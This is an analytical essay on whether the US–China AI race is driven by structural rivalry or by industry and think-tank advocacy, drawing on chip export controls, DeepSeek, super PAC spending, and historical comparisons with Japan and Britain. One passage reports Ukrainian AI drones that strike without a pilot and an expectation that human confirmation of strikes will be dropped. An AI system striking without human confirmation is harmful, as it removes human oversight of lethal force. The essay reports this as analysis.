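The United States and China respond to each other's moves on chips, minerals and weapons. China restricted mineral exports within days of foreign measures, and the United States tightened its export controls whenever Chinese buyers found a way around them. This fits the structural explanation, but China would probably have retaliated in the same way whether Washington had acted from fear or ambition, so its reactions are weak evidence of what started the exchange.

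On AGI, the United States is mostly reacting to China, not the reverse. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report in The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon and think today's methods will probably not be enough to reach it. Transformer adds that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state programme would need. American officials who respond to a Chinese race to AGI are therefore responding to a forecast. This is the best evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's thesis, though a secret Chinese programme could overturn it.

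The United States has not raced consistently either, as Rendall and colleagues point out, since it let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

### Does policy follow breakthroughs or campaigns?

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's AI order. According to Transformer, David Sacks then said the model showed that Trump had been right to revoke it. But Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order, so the Chinese model's release gave him a justification for a decision he had already made.

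The ban on H20 sales came within three months of R1's release and may have been a response to it. Washington lifted the ban that July, but no Chinese setback explains why.

No Chinese breakthrough in AI explains the timing of the October 2022 controls. They came 19 months after Schmidt's commission recommended tighter limits on chipmaking machines. This sequence fits the advocacy explanation, but the commission was promoting a policy that the first Trump administration had already begun. The drafters wanted to act while China was still weak in chipmaking, which fits a choice to pursue US primacy better than it fits structure or advocacy.

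A realist could reply that a prudent state acts before its rival succeeds. This is reasonable, but it weakens the test, because the structural explanation then fits policies adopted either before or after a breakthrough.

The most direct response to a breakthrough was the testing order of 2026. It followed an American model, Anthropic's Mythos, and led to more caution.

### Does policy last across presidents?

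He and Heeks trace Washington's shift to balancing against China to President Obama's "Pivot to Asia" in 2011, six years before China's main AI plan. The rivalry therefore began before arguments in Washington about a race to AGI. The aim of leading China in AI has also lasted through two changes of president since 2021.

The reasons and methods have changed more. Belief in imminent AGI grew under Biden and declined under Trump, whose officials preferred to spread American technology abroad. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes Washington's national security experts as angry that an administration promising to win the race had resumed chip sales to China.

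These changes match the shift in whom the government listened to, from think tanks worried about advanced AI to investors and executives close to Trump. Advocates therefore seem to have influenced how Washington competed more than whether it did.

### Do promoters gain?

AI companies and investors spend heavily to promote the race argument. Transformer reports that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on American elections. It raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta funded a group that ran advertisements about the race. The AI Now Institute argues that combining economic and security goals in one contest wins companies support from their own government and perhaps from others.

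However, the race's promoters can profit from it without having caused it. Better evidence of their influence would be a decision that helps them but makes little sense as a response to the rival. The H200 sales come closest, because the US government allowed Nvidia to sell China the chips it most lacked. In 2022, by contrast, officials imposed export controls that hurt Nvidia and American equipment makers.

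Promoters of the rivalry can gain in China as well as in the United States. Huawei, for example, increased its share of the Chinese market while officials pressed companies to buy domestic chips.

### Do other pairs of states race?

Russia and Ukraine provide the clearest example of a reaction in military AI. A pilot steers an ordinary attack drone by radio, so an enemy can defeat it by jamming the signal. Späth describes how Ukrainian developers responded by putting cameras and AI on the drone, so that it can lock on to a moving target and strike without a pilot. More than 200 Ukrainian companies now help to make such drones. Ukraine says a human still confirms every strike, but Späth expects it to give up that check because the delay leads to deaths. This contest did not need a story about AGI to start, but the two countries are at war, and states at peace feel less pressure.

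India and Pakistan are rivals but are not fighting a full-scale war. India set up a Defence AI Council in 2019, and Pakistan's air force opened an AI centre in 2020. Pakistan may have been reacting to India, or both may have been following the great powers. Britain and France compete for laboratories and investment, but neither tries to block the other's access to chips.

For military AI, this is roughly the pattern a realist would expect, with hostile states racing and friendly ones competing for business. For AGI, the United States and China can't be compared with another pair of states, because only they have the companies and the compute. Späth says that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for these two, but he assumes this without comparing them with other states.

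During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had plenty of reason to fear each other, but He and Heeks quote a warning that Americans twice inflated Soviet strength, in the supposed "bomber gap" and then the "missile gap". Both real rivalry and exaggeration contributed to that contest, so finding one in the AI contest does not rule out the other.

### Do private reasons match public ones?

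The evidence is thinnest here, resting mainly on press accounts of what Biden's staff said in private about beating China, why Trump postponed the testing order, and what Altman told intelligence officials in 2017.

In each case, talk of China may have served another aim, such as a lead, less regulation or public money. But the unnamed sources behind these accounts may have had motives of their own. Rendall and colleagues think some promoters probably believe their own story. A sincere advocate and someone facing a real threat would both give the same reasons in private as in public, so consistent reasons can't show which of the two a person is.

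The comparison has little evidence of private views on the Chinese side, because few similar leaks have come from Beijing. Outsiders can read what Chinese leaders publish and see what they buy and restrict, but can rarely check whether those leaders privately fear an American superintelligence.

### Three objections

#### Structure can explain almost anything after the fact

A realist can explain a US ban on selling a chip as an attempt to weaken a rival, and a decision to sell it as a way to protect the US supply of minerals or make the rival dependent. Because realism can accommodate either decision after the fact, a fair test needs a prediction made beforehand, for example that two rivals will never sell each other the input they consider decisive. The H200 approvals would count against that prediction. A realist could answer that Washington did not consider the chips decisive, but would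 then have to accept that leaders' beliefs determine how much structure matters, which is close to Wendt's position.

#### Process tracing finds the advocates it looks for

Process tracing means following a decision step by step through documents and interviews to see what caused it. A researcher who starts with people who talked about a race and traces their activities forward will find meetings, donations and friendly officials. Most large policies would produce such a trail, because lobbyists are active on most of them.

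Researchers can use two checks to help judge whether structure or advocacy produced the race. They can look for advocates who failed, such as Schmidt's commission, which got far less Pentagon spending on AI than it had asked for. They can also look for evidence that would be unlikely if advocacy had not mattered, such as a 2022 memo recommending chip controls because AGI was near, though no such memo is public.

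Reviews and collections of essays can have the same bias. He and Heeks searched for works that use the phrase "AI cold war", which excludes work that discusses AI competition in other terms. The anthology announced in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) set out to challenge the framing, so its essays are not evidence of how many experts reject it. The essays may still be right, but other evidence is needed to establish that.

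#### Advocates may succeed only where rivalry already exists

Warnings about China persuaded officials who already worried about Taiwan, industrial espionage and the Chinese navy. The same warnings about Canada would not have persuaded them. This is a serious objection to the claim that advocates created the whole rivalry, but Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument concerns only the race to superintelligence. Advocates could still have made an ordinary rivalry more dangerous.

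Wendt would add that earlier choices and speeches may have helped to create the rivalry, so its existence by 2017 does not prove that structure produced it.

### The same advocates and an allied rival

One way to test whether the chip controls depended on the existing US–China rivalry is to consider what Washington would have done if China had been an American ally with American troops on its soil. In this scenario, China still publishes its 2017 plan and later produces DeepSeek and Huawei's chips, and Altman, Schmidt and Wang give the same warnings about it. If Washington would still have tried to hold back China's whole chip industry, advocates and the promise of AI are enough to explain the controls. If not, the rivalry was necessary.

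Japan in the 1980s is a partial test. Its companies overtook American ones in memory chips, and the American industry campaigned for help, warning that the armed forces might come to depend on Japanese suppliers. Washington negotiated a chip trade agreement in 1986, put 100% tariffs on some Japanese electronics in 1987 and helped pay for Sematech, a research consortium of American chip companies, but it did not try to stop Japan from making advanced chips.

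An alliance gave less protection when the technology seemed decisive. In 1946 Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, although British scientists had helped to build the bomb. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, but the United States did not treat the British programme as a threat and resumed close nuclear cooperation in 1958.

The diffusion rule limited chip sales even to Poland, a NATO ally, though it did so partly to keep chips from reaching China. The Trump administration soon dropped the rule to avoid offending friendly countries.

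If the rival had been a US ally, the same advocates would probably have won subsidies, tariffs and secrecy about the most powerful models, but a campaign to hold back the ally's chip industry seems unlikely.

This conclusion deserves only moderate trust. Japan depended on the United States for its defence, and nobody thought that memory chips would give their maker control of the world. If leaders believed that AI would, they might fear even an ally. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* similarly warns that an American bid for decisive advantage could provoke allies as well as rivals.

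If China were a US ally, much else would also be different, including trade, espionage and the dispute over Taiwan. The advocates could not have made quite the same arguments either, because Amodei and Aschenbrenner both warned that an authoritarian state might get powerful AI first. That warning would make little sense if the rival were a democracy.

The comparison also cannot show whether rivalry with China would have been enough to produce the race without the advocates. The closest evidence is what Washington did before ideas about imminent AGI became popular there. It restricted exports to two companies, Huawei and SMIC, in 2019 and 2020, then restricted exports of a whole class of chips to all of China in 2022.
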